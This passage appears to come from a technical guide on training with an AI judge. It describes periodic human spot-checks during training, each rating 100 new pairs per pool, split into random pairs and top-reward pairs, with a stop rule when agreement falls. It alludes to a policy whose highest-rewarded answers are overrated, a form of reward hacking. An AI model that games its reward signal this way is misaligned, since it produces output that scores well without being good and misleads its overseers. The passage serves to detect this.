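During training, the developer repeats a smaller check at fixed intervals, such as whenever the average reward has risen by a set amount. For each pool, five people rate 100 new pairs from the current policy, for a total of 1,000 ratings across both pools. Half of the pairs are random, and the other half contain the answers with the highest rewards, where overrated answers are most likely to appear. The developer calculates agreement separately for each half because it will normally differ between them. With 50 pairs in each half, the margin of error is about 12 points at 75% agreement, so this check can detect a collapse like the one in the taxi example but not a small decline. If agreement in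 either pool falls below the level set at the start, the developer stops training on the judge's scores for that pool and collects new human labels on the answers that caused the fall.
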